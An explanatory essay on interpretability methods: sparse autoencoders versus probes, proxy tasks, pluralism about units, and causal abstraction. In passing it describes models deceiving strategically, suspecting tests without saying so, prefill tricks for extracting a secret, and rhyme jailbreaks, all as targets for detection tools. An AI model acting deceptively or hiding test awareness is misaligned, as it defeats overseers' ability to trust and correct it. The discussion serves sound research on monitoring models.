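The team changed its mind in large part because of its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. SAE researchers usually compared designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. If two SAEs both used 50 latents per token, for example, the one that reconstructed the activations more accurately counted as better. An error of zero would mean that the latents lost nothing. But the team thought zero error was unrealistic, and it could not say what a smaller nonzero error meant or how small the error had to be for any particular use.

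The number can't be used to answer these questions because, like the training loss, it measures how much is missing, not whether it matters. The team had reason to suspect that concepts were missing, because larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller SAEs had left in their error. A fairly low error doesn't guarantee that the latents are right either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered less than a tenth of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

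The team learned more by testing SAEs on a practical task. In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on using SAEs to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a probe that read only a few interpretable latents to work well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in its training data. But a linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks, and the probes on latents did worse. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, a loss that the size of the reconstruction error would not have revealed.

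After testing SAE probes on 113 datasets, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) called for more comparisons between SAEs and strong alternatives in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Kantamneni and Engels report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer SAE designs had lower reconstruction error but did not make significantly better probes.

A reader of that post replied that even an ideal SAE, with a latent for every feature and no error, might do worse than an ordinary probe, because the model may not represent the property at the chosen layer or may represent it through many features at once. An ordinary probe can combine many weakly relevant directions, while an SAE probe is limited to a few latents. A poor score on a task therefore doesn't show that a unit misdescribes the model. Another participant conceded that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted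 SAEs only for discovery, but added that an SAE would be much less useful in practice if it captured the model's concepts and not the ones people need.

The team nevertheless wants ambitious reverse engineering to face the same kind of test, and expects this proposal to be controversial. Gao would measure progress by ever stricter tests of the explanations themselves, while the team would measure it by what the explanations allow someone to do. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and would welcome a complicated method that verifiably solved an important task. It wants results within about ten years and thinks long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps. But the standard is poorly suited to an account of a network that becomes useful only when nearly complete, because that account will fail every task until then.

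### Looking for something unknown

SAEs did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that track whether a model can recall facts about the person or place in a text. When researchers already know which concept they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead. They can fit a probe or a steering vector directly to the concept using prompts that differ mainly in that concept, while an SAE may have no latent for it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", which are boring but work.

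*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, between tasks that take a concept as input and tasks that produce one as output. "Does this text mention dogs?" is the first kind, and "Which concepts predict how many clicks a headline gets?" is the second. Latents can't hold more information about a text than the activations they are computed from, so a detector for a known concept loses no information by reading the activations instead. Someone looking for an unknown concept has far too many candidates to try, and an SAE supplies a varied list that is short enough to search.

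Movva and colleagues used an SAE in this way on news headlines. They trained it on numerical representations of the text, picked out latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe what each one responded to. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model for them directly. Researchers can then label the headlines for the concept and test the hypothesis without using the latent again, so even a flawed latent can be useful for discovery. For example, a latent that responds to only 60% of headlines about protests can still lead researchers to the hypothesis that protests attract readers, even though it would miss the other 40% if used to detect such headlines.

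The distinction between known and unknown concepts has since become less sharp. The original title of the paper by Peng and colleagues ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The version published in 2026 drops those words and mentions increasingly positive results for known concepts too.

There are also doubts about how much SAEs add to discovery. They helped Kantamneni and colleagues spot accidental patterns in datasets, such as AI-written texts in one collection ending more often with a full stop. Ordinary probes could reveal the same patterns, though with more effort. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated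 answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Four cases are a small sample, and guessing a cause isn't evidence that the guess is right. Still, discovery needs a baseline as much as detection does, because you can't credit a unit with a discovery unless you know what researchers would have thought of without it.

### Tasks that test understanding

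The team defends proxy tasks against the common complaint that they are narrow metrics that have little to do with understanding. They argue that an explanation leads to predictions, and that the task can be to check one of them. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whose project the team supervised, compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the base models they came from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where a reasoning model reconsiders a step. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They suspected that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model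 and used the reasoning model only to determine when to apply a steering vector that made the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This result supports their explanation whether or not anyone finds the steering vector interpretable.

Karvonen and colleagues test predictions about small changes to a prompt. In one example, a program has a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The code actually multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2, which gives 2 to 11. If the names "max" and "min" cause the error, renaming them should remove it. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in only one of 30 with the names a and b.

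To turn such experiments into a proxy task, the researchers showed an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then let the agent use one of three tools that read the model's activations, among them an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other, so the agent could see what the model represented but had to guess which of those concepts affected the behaviour.

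Nobody needs these predictions for their own sake, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and observe the result. Karvonen and colleagues chose the task because its answers can be checked. Developers use interpretability tools on questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether a model suspects a test without saying so, and failure on the easier task is a bad sign for these harder questions. The tools may be failing to extract causal relationships that the activations contain. But Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that activations may be inherently incomplete for causal claims, in which case a tool would need access to weights or circuits. That would support Bushnaq and Chughtai's case against decomposing activations in isolation, and a test of usefulness would have given researchers a reason to want more complete units.

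### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Any measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of these and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their proxies could diverge from the goal, test them on different data, and replace any that no longer track it.

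This can work, as when Smith and colleagues found the weakness in their SAE probes by testing them on new jailbreaks. But researchers can check only for failures they think of, and the team gives no rule for what result should make them abandon a proxy. Researchers also can't compare a proxy with the goal itself until the models in question exist.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter condition in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail on the goal. The lie detector, for example, might respond to an intention to deceive or to a particular phrase. If every lie in the benchmark contains the phrase, no score can distinguish these explanations, but testing a few lies without the phrase could. Researchers can use the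 condition to decide which test to add, though they still have to think of the rival explanation themselves.

A reader of the team's post suggested giving current models the traits expected in more capable ones. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue. A more capable model may recognise this trick, so the reader proposed teaching a current model about it and then trying it again. A team member approved of using such models to test a narrow effect, but doubted that open-ended study of them would reveal much that generalises.

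*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that competition with simpler methods could also crowd out understanding, and it asks researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a metric. The team partly addresses this by requiring only new methods to beat simpler ones, while an explanation just has to yield a non-trivial prediction that turns out to be right. However, the team also thinks that most contributions to safety are currently methods, since findings about today's models may not apply to future ones. Researchers who accept this will still spend most of their time competing with simpler methods.

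Nanda's team allows projects to begin from curiosity but suggests looking for a proxy task after about two weeks. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before that. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two before a direction worth testing emerged. Nanda's team accepts that starting that project from a proxy task might have led nowhere, but attributes its success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

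Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replies to the team with the story of Galileo, whose telescope impressed the Venetian Senate because it made distant ships visible hours earlier. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo hoped to shed light on the scientific disputes of his time, and Bau agreed. With that correction, Galileo resembles the disciplined explorer the team has in mind. But his discovery would have met only half of the team's standard, because it gave objective evidence about a theory but served no practical goal that anyone could have named beforehand.

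The team grants that its approach may miss some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It argues only that the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because many people already prefer to follow their curiosity. It is unsure whether too many people work on ambitious reverse engineering in particular. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations and consider none preferable for every purpose.

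## The case for using several kinds of unit

The units that help one team study how a model adds numbers may be of little use to another team that wants to stop the same model from answering in the wrong language. Pluralists accept this because they start from explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that understanding a complicated system often takes several models that divide it along different lines, each suited to a different aim. A pluralist can agree with Gao that units should capture causes, and with Nanda's team that they should be useful, without assuming that there is only one correct way to divide a network.

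### Levels of mechanism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the assumption that a network has a single correct set of units the One True Decomposition. They find it in the field's language, such as Bereska and Gavves's phrase "the true, disentangled features". It also affects how researchers interpret their results. When a larger SAE splits one latent into several narrower ones, many take this as a sign that the method hasn't found the right latents yet. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no right level of detail to find.

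Their alternative comes from the way philosophers describe mechanisms in biology. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon, and a part of one mechanism often contains another. In an account of how a brain circuit works, the firing of a neuron can count as a single step. A lower-level account describes how ion channels in the neuron's membrane open and close to make it fire. Both accounts are mechanistic, and Williams and colleagues see no need to treat the lower-level one as more real.

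Neural networks have similar nesting. Researchers studied a small network trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The network represents its inputs by sines and cosines. After checking every possible input, the researchers concluded that its MLP in effect multiplies these together. One hypothesis about how it does this was that it approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives xy. Later work found that it approximates an integral instead. The first hypothesis about the lower level was wrong, but "it multiplies" can still describe what the MLP achieves.

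Williams and colleagues argue that which level matters most depends largely on what researchers are trying to do. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors a unique real structure. They also want researchers to use behaviour more when looking for mechanisms. Two algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary inputs may fail on different unusual ones, so a careful record of a model's mistakes can help show which algorithm it uses.

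They cite Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of science who writes mostly about biology, in support of their pluralism. In *The landscape of integrative pluralism* (2023), Mitchell argues that every useful model leaves things out. A model that included every feature at every scale would be more like a duplicate of the system, and would help scientists little more than the system itself does. Treating a network's entire computation graph as one unit has the same drawback.

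One of Mitchell's examples is the folding of a protein into its working shape. Physicists model the energies of the possible shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically, because it is attracted to only some parts of the protein and this affects the folding. They ignore the other molecules in a cell. Biologists include some of those molecules, such as chaperones, which affect how proteins fold. These models can all be right about the same protein, but none translates easily into another because each includes things the others omit.

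### Eggs and cubes

A small invented example shows what different divisions of one network are good for. Suppose a vision model has to say whether an object is a red egg, a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube. At one layer it represents colour by a number r, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape by a number s, which is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The next layer computes a score for each answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest score:

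- red cube: r + s
- red egg: r − s
- blue cube: −r + s
- blue egg: −r − s

The model also uses weaker clues. Blue eggs in its training images were often furry, so fur adds 0.5 to the score for a blue egg. The researchers don't know any of this at the start, and they have twenty images to work with.

They could use two units, colour and shape, which explain how the model reaches its answers. For a red egg, the four scores are 0, 2, −2 and 0, so the model answers "red egg". If the researchers change only r, from 1 to −1, the scores become −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the answer changes to "blue egg", as anyone who knew the two units would predict. But the same person would wrongly predict "red egg" for a furry egg of a very pale red. With r at 0.1, the two units give "red egg" a score of 1.1 and "blue egg" 0.9, but the fur raises "blue egg" to 1.4, so the model answers "blue egg". If none of the twenty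 images looked like this, the two units would have seemed to account for nearly everything.

Or they could use four units, one for each kind of object. Software testers do something similar when they sort a program's possible inputs into classes that it should treat alike, then test each class. If the model's internal values are similar within each class and different between classes, a researcher who wants to know whether small changes to an image can fool the model can examine four cases instead of every possible image. The blue-egg unit can also include the fur, which colour and shape leave out. However, these units don't show that red eggs and red cubes share a colour value. Suppose the developers retrain the model, using only pictures of eggs, to count orange as red. The model would probably start calling orange cubes red as well, but someone who thought in terms of four separate objects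 would have no reason to expect any change in how it labels cubes.

Finally, they could use twenty units, one for each image. A list of what the model does on each image is exactly right about those images, and if they were the only possible inputs, it would be enough to verify the model completely. Such units also suit facts that a model has memorised. No rule leads from a celebrity's name to their date of birth, so there may be nothing more general to find. But the list doesn't predict what the egg classifier will do with a twenty-first image. A researcher who guessed from the most similar of the twenty might choose one with the same background but a different object.

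In this example the next layer reads colour and shape by construction, so there is a correct answer to what the model's main variables are. The four object units and the twenty image units are still better for some purposes, but the example doesn't rule out a single true division. Bushnaq's animal example comes closer to ruling one out, because some circuits read the elephant direction while others read the attributes that make it up. Even there, each circuit reads something definite. So far researchers have firmly established a network's own variables only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. In a language model they have to choose units without knowing what the model's own variables are.

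### The unit as a hypothesis

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) think researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method happened to give promising results. For example, a team that trains an SAE gets latents and goes on to explain the behaviour in terms of latents. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to matter, researchers can check whether the rest of the layer still supports the computation without it. If a pattern across many neurons seems to matter, they can check whether a few of those neurons are enough.

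This is the first of five principles. Hu and colleagues also give a preliminary principle, numbered zero, that applies to all five: what researchers observe depends partly on how they measure it. For example, results can change with the choice of replacement values in an ablation or the choice of output metric in activation patching.

Much of the support comes from neuroscience, which met similar problems earlier. Researchers could still decode a task's variables from the combined activity of many neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those variables. A study of only those responsive neurons would have missed this. Single neurons can still be a suitable unit, since changing some of the interpretable neurons in artificial vision networks changes what the network does.

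The second principle distinguishes the information a system contains from the information it uses. Neuroscientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, language models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

Under the third principle, researchers who have found that a component affects a behaviour must still work out what it does. When neuroscientists briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Self-repair in language models can cause the opposite error by making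 an ablated attention head look less important than it was, and the size of this effect varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs and to derive several predictions from that hypothesis, including which quantities should stay the same.

The fourth principle concerns how components depend on each other. In one experiment, mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the delay, neurons on both sides of the anterior lateral motor cortex showed activity that predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could therefore maintain the plan, and a connection between them let the intact side restore the other. Silencing only one side would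 not have shown this, because that side might have recovered on its own.

Finally, researchers should recheck their choice of unit by testing what stays the same when conditions change. In some language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out stays fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the attention heads involved change. An explanation in terms of the algorithm will then hold across more of these changes than one in terms of heads. The check might also support the original units, or show that several levels capture different parts of the mechanism.

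The principles therefore allow for several kinds of unit but don't require them, since one kind could turn out to be the right one. They also leave a lot to judgement. Hu and colleagues don't want researchers to search every level, but they give no rule for when to stop.

### How much detail an explanation needs

Philosophers of science have had a related argument about whether adding detail improves a mechanistic explanation. One of its main examples is Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. Their model gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular mechanism behind it. The philosopher Carl Craver concluded that the model was only a "mechanism sketch". He wrote in a 2007 book that good explanations in neuroscience describe "all and only" the components and other features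 relevant to the phenomenon (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). This standard comes close to the demand for causally complete units.

Critics answered that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of lung cancer. Tobacco smoke contains several carcinogens, and each accounts for only a small share of cases. Smoking accounts for most cases, and it is what doctors try to change. An explanation that named a single chemical instead would be more detailed but would account for fewer cases.

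According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies having claimed that more detail is always better. In a 2020 reply to critics, Craver and David Kaplan argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that the phenomenon being explained determines which details are relevant. They describe the phenomenon as a contrast between what happened and some alternative. For example, explaining why a language model refused instead of answering requires different details from explaining why it refused politely instead of rudely.

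It is still hard to say how much detail an explanation needs. Small changes in the forces between molecules would make some difference to how a gas behaves, but physicists can explain its pressure well enough without describing those forces exactly. So a detail isn't relevant just because it makes some difference. Craver and Kaplan look for a norm by which an explanation can be complete without such details.

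Another approach asks whether coarse variables make the finer ones unnecessary. A coarse variable C screens off a fine variable F from an outcome E if

P(E | C, F) = P(E | C)

which means that once you know C, learning F doesn't change your prediction of E. In the egg classifier, colour and shape screen off the size of the object, if size plays no part in the scores. They don't screen off fur, although with strongly coloured objects they almost seem to. This gives researchers something to test when they leave part of a network out of an explanation. But a test on twenty images would show only that the omission was harmless on those twenty.

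Baetu (2015) complained in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* that philosophers asked for explanations that included every relevant feature of a mechanism but didn't specify how anyone could show that an explanation had them all. Baetu suggested showing this with simulations of mathematical models. The complaint applies to both fields, but interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can test a circuit's faithfulness directly.

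### Genes as units of investigation

The gene is a precedent for a unit that researchers rely on without agreeing on how to draw its boundaries. A cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, often removes sections called introns from the copy, and uses the rest to build a protein. Biologists sometimes count the introns as part of the gene and sometimes don't. Some sceptics have argued that the word "gene" has outlived its usefulness, partly because it gives no unique way to divide up the genome.

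C. Kenneth Waters, a philosopher of biology, replies that a gene is always a gene *for* something. In the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, a claim about a gene has four parts: a DNA sequence n, which determines a linear sequence l, in a product p, in a cellular context c. Suppose a stretch of DNA consists of 300 letters that specify part of a protein, an intron of 500 letters, and 200 letters that specify the rest of the protein. The gene for the original RNA copy is 1,000 letters long, while the gene for the protein is 500 letters long and comes in two pieces. Both answers are correct, because the length of the gene depends on which product the biologist specifies.

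An older concept of the gene requires even less knowledge of the mechanism. In fruit flies, a difference in one gene can determine whether the eyes are red or purple, given the right genetic background and environment. Geneticists could follow this difference from one generation to the next before anyone knew what genes were made of. It is still unclear whether the gene's function is to help produce eye colour, because mutations in it affect several other traits too. Similarly, the effect of a language model's refusal direction on refusals doesn't show what the direction is for.

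Biologists and funding agencies often justify the attention to genes with the theory that genes direct all the basic processes of life. Philosophers have found many faults in that theory, but Waters argues that laboratory research never depended on it. On this account, biologists study genes because differences in genes let them trace and manipulate a wide range of processes, and a modest theory of how cells copy and use DNA is enough to explain why this works. Waters calls this investigative pragmatics.

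This is encouraging for people who judge units by investigative value, but genetics had advantages that interpretability may lack. Breeding experiments reproduced the same differences many times, and the modest theory explained physically how a change in DNA changes a protein. Researchers can reproduce the effect of steering with a latent, but they often lack a comparable explanation of how steering produces it. A geneticist can also learn a lot from one gene while ignoring the rest of the genome, whereas a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe has to worry about the parts that nobody has manipulated.

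### Whether anything goes

Pluralism could become an excuse. If a latent doesn't match the model's variables, its defenders can say it describes another level, and if it fails at one task, they can say it suits a different one. In a review, Plutynski describes Mitchell's *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003) as an attempt to find a middle ground between reductionism and an "anything goes" pluralism. Mitchell's main safeguard is that all scientific models concern the same world, so scientists may accept several models that leave out different things, but not models that contradict each other.

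Some explanations can't be combined. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two studies that explained the same model, which had learned an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. A pluralist can't accept both as two perspectives, because at least one of them must be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer criteria for choosing between such explanations. An explanation has to make testable predictions and identify a causal chain from the cause to the phenomenon. Beyond that, researchers should prefer one that fits the data they already had, continues to fit new data, and is simple. It should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation E would increase

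log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here P(data | E) is the probability of the existing data if E is true, and k(E) measures how complicated E is. An explanation with a superfluous part fails this test, because removing the part would lower k(E) without making the fit worse. The list of twenty images fits its data perfectly, but it is long and fits no new data. The explanation based on colour and shape is much shorter and fits new data much better, despite the furry egg. The criteria won't settle every case, since simplicity alone has several definitions that can rank explanations differently.

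One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions is that an explanation must refer to real entities within the model. This may be awkward for Williams and colleagues, who don't want to judge decompositions by their match to a unique real structure. They can both be right if a network contains several real structures, as a body contains both organs and cells. But even then, usefulness alone doesn't make a unit real. For example, a latent that reflects a pattern in the training data may give a researcher a good idea even though nothing later in the model uses it and it isn't part of any mechanism.

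So a pluralist can say that a unit is wrong, provided that someone has made a claim about it. Suppose researchers label a latent "deception". If it stays inactive when the model deceives people in new situations, and changing it affects only the model's tone, then the label is wrong whichever level they choose. A pluralist can also say that the four object units misdescribe what the next layer of the egg classifier reads, because what it reads doesn't depend on who is asking. But the pluralist won't conclude that the object units are wrong for testing the classifier.

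The purpose of an investigation can rule out a level of description, as a dispute in the comments on *Interpretability through two lenses* shows. The essay, which is about borrowing methods from physics, proposes looking for general principles of language models in addition to features and circuits. Its example is thermodynamics, which describes vast numbers of molecules by a few variables such as temperature and pressure. A commenter objected that failures of alignment are often narrow. If a one-sentence rhyme can jailbreak a model, a variable that averages over millions of parameters won't reveal it, because the average doesn't screen off the rhyme from the model's answer. The author replied that a principle could be a useful guide without being precise or practical. That may be true, but it isn't a reason to use such a variable to look for jailbreaks.

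Comparing levels can provide a further check, though philosophers disagree about how closely scientists should connect them. Mitchell wants scientists to integrate their accounts when they explain a particular phenomenon. *Pluralism and complexity without integration?* (Deulofeu and Suárez, 2023) uses examples from biology to argue that this isn't always the best strategy. Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to attempt it, because an account in terms of attention heads and one in terms of latents have no terms in common and so may contradict each other without anyone noticing. Researchers can check for a contradiction by working out what each account predicts for the same intervention and then making the intervention. Causal abstraction, which Williams and colleagues cite as a sign of pluralism within the field, offers a formal way to link a high-level account to a low-level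 one.

None of these constraints stops researchers from choosing the question after they have seen the result. A team whose latents fail to predict a model's behaviour could decide afterwards that the latents were only meant for exploration. Williams and colleagues hope that philosophy will help distinguish real obstacles from side effects of a particular way of dividing networks, but give no test for this. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they want to explain, in enough detail to determine what kind of organisation the explanation must capture. If a team writes this down before the experiment, along with the results that would make it give up its units, other researchers can see whether the units failed.

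## Causal abstraction and whether it picks out one explanation

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a certain algorithm. An algorithm abstracts a network if every change to one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as a matching change inside the network. A unit that passes this test looks like one of the model's own variables, which is what advocates of causally complete units want to find. But the result depends on how much freedom researchers have in matching the algorithm to the network. With enough freedom, they can match almost any algorithm to it.

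### Swapping an intermediate value

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose you think the network adds a and b first, and then adds c. You can write this hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The network is also a causal model, whose variables are its activations and whose rules follow from its weights. An alignment map connects the two models by assigning a part of the network to each variable of the algorithm and translating that part's activations into values of the variable. For instance, it might assign a group of neurons in the first layer to S and specify which of their activations count as S = 9. It usually leaves some parts of the network unassigned.

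You test the map with an interchange intervention. You run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the neurons assigned to S. Then you run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. In the algorithm, the same swap changes S from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the output should change from 6 to 12. If the network now outputs 12, it matches the algorithm on this swap.

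Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the map covers. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. You must get the same result whether you intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and run it on the algorithm.

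Real networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This score needs to be compared with a baseline, because guessing already gives 50% on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers.

A single match between a hypothesis's prediction and the network's output is weak evidence, as the example above shows. If the network added b and c first, the swap would replace b + c = 5 with 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. If it added a and c first, the output would be 2 + 10 = 12. The source (4, 6, 9) separates the three hypotheses, because they predict 13, 16 and 15. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares such hypotheses in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, it considers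 five possible states, in which the layer has added none of the numbers, one of the three pairs, or all of them. It uses the task to show the problems with partially faithful abstractions, which match the network on only some swaps.

### Variables spread across neurons

A single variable in an algorithm may be represented by several neurons together. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Two of the network's neurons process the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other ReLU(x₂ − x₁). For the inputs 5 and 3 their values are 2 and 0, for 3 and 5 they are 0 and 2, and for equal inputs both are 0. The pair matches only when both values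 are 0, so one neuron alone is not enough to determine whether it matches.

When researchers trained a network on this task, they could not find any groups of neurons that worked as the algorithm's variables. But they did find the variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Distributed alignment search is the method for finding such rotations.

The sum shows why a rotation can help. Suppose two neurons store S and c in mixed form:

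n₁ = 0.6S + 0.8c

n₂ = 0.8S − 0.6c

The next layer computes 1.4n₁ + 0.2n₂, which equals S + c. For the base (1, 2, 3), the neurons have the values (4.2, 0.6), and for the source (4, 5, 6) they have (10.2, 3.6). If you swap only n₁, the output is 14.4. If you swap only n₂, it is 6.6. Neither is the 12 that the algorithm predicts. But S lies along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and you can swap just the part of the activation along v:

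new = base + (v · source − v · base) v

The two dot products are 9 and 3, so the new activation is (4.2, 0.6) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.8, 5.4). The output is then 12.

We know v in this example because we built the layer, but distributed alignment search has to learn it. Researchers choose the algorithm and decide how many dimensions each variable gets. The method then performs many swaps in rotated coordinates and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Finally, researchers measure the accuracy on swaps they did not use for training.

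An SAE doesn't need a hypothesis about the algorithm, but *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both SAEs and this method as ways of translating activations into new variables, with supervision for this method and without it for SAEs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also groups them together, since both read a feature's value by projecting an activation onto a line. Causal abstraction theory fits SAEs less closely, because it assumes the translation is reversible and an SAE leaves some reconstruction error.

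Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe many other methods in the same terms. Activation patching is an interchange intervention. Ablation and circuit analysis amount to testing small algorithms with three variables, two of which feed into the third. They also define graded faithfulness, which scores how similar the network's result is to the algorithm's after each intervention and combines the scores, for instance by averaging. Interchange intervention accuracy is the simplest case, with a score of 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. This shared framework makes it easier to compare claims about different units, but it doesn't settle which alignment maps researchers should allow.

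### A map for every algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require alignment maps to be rotations, and more flexible maps could capture information that doesn't lie along straight lines. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if an alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under mild assumptions any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that performs the task, so causal abstraction can't show which of those algorithms the network uses.

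The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different activations to different inputs. For every possible output, each layer must also have some activation that would produce it. The network must be large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit each step of the algorithm, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that some of these conditions can fail in theory, but think they hold well enough in practice. They also prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different activations to different inputs, if one ignores rounding.

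The sum shows roughly how such a map works. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can recover a, b and c, compute S and put it in its own coordinate. Suppose you then set S to 9 and leave c at 3. You can define the reverse map to turn these values into an activation that makes the later layers output 12. The network gives the predicted answer, but the map computed the sum. The same method would work for an algorithm that starts with a − b and later adds 2b + c.

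Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps, comparing rotations with more flexible maps built from reversible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, a rotation found the two intermediate results well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third. Flexible maps had close to perfect accuracy in every layer. They also reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights.

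The language models were tested on indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy before the models were trained. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learn the task.

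Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes it possible to recover the variable with simpler maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The experiment is still a strong argument for reporting the map's complexity along with the accuracy, and for running the same search on an untrained network.

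### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

Rotations avoid the trick because they treat every activation the same way. In the two-neuron example, the swap always moves the activation along v, so you can't choose a convenient activation for each combination of S and c. The later layers must produce the right answer from whatever activation results.

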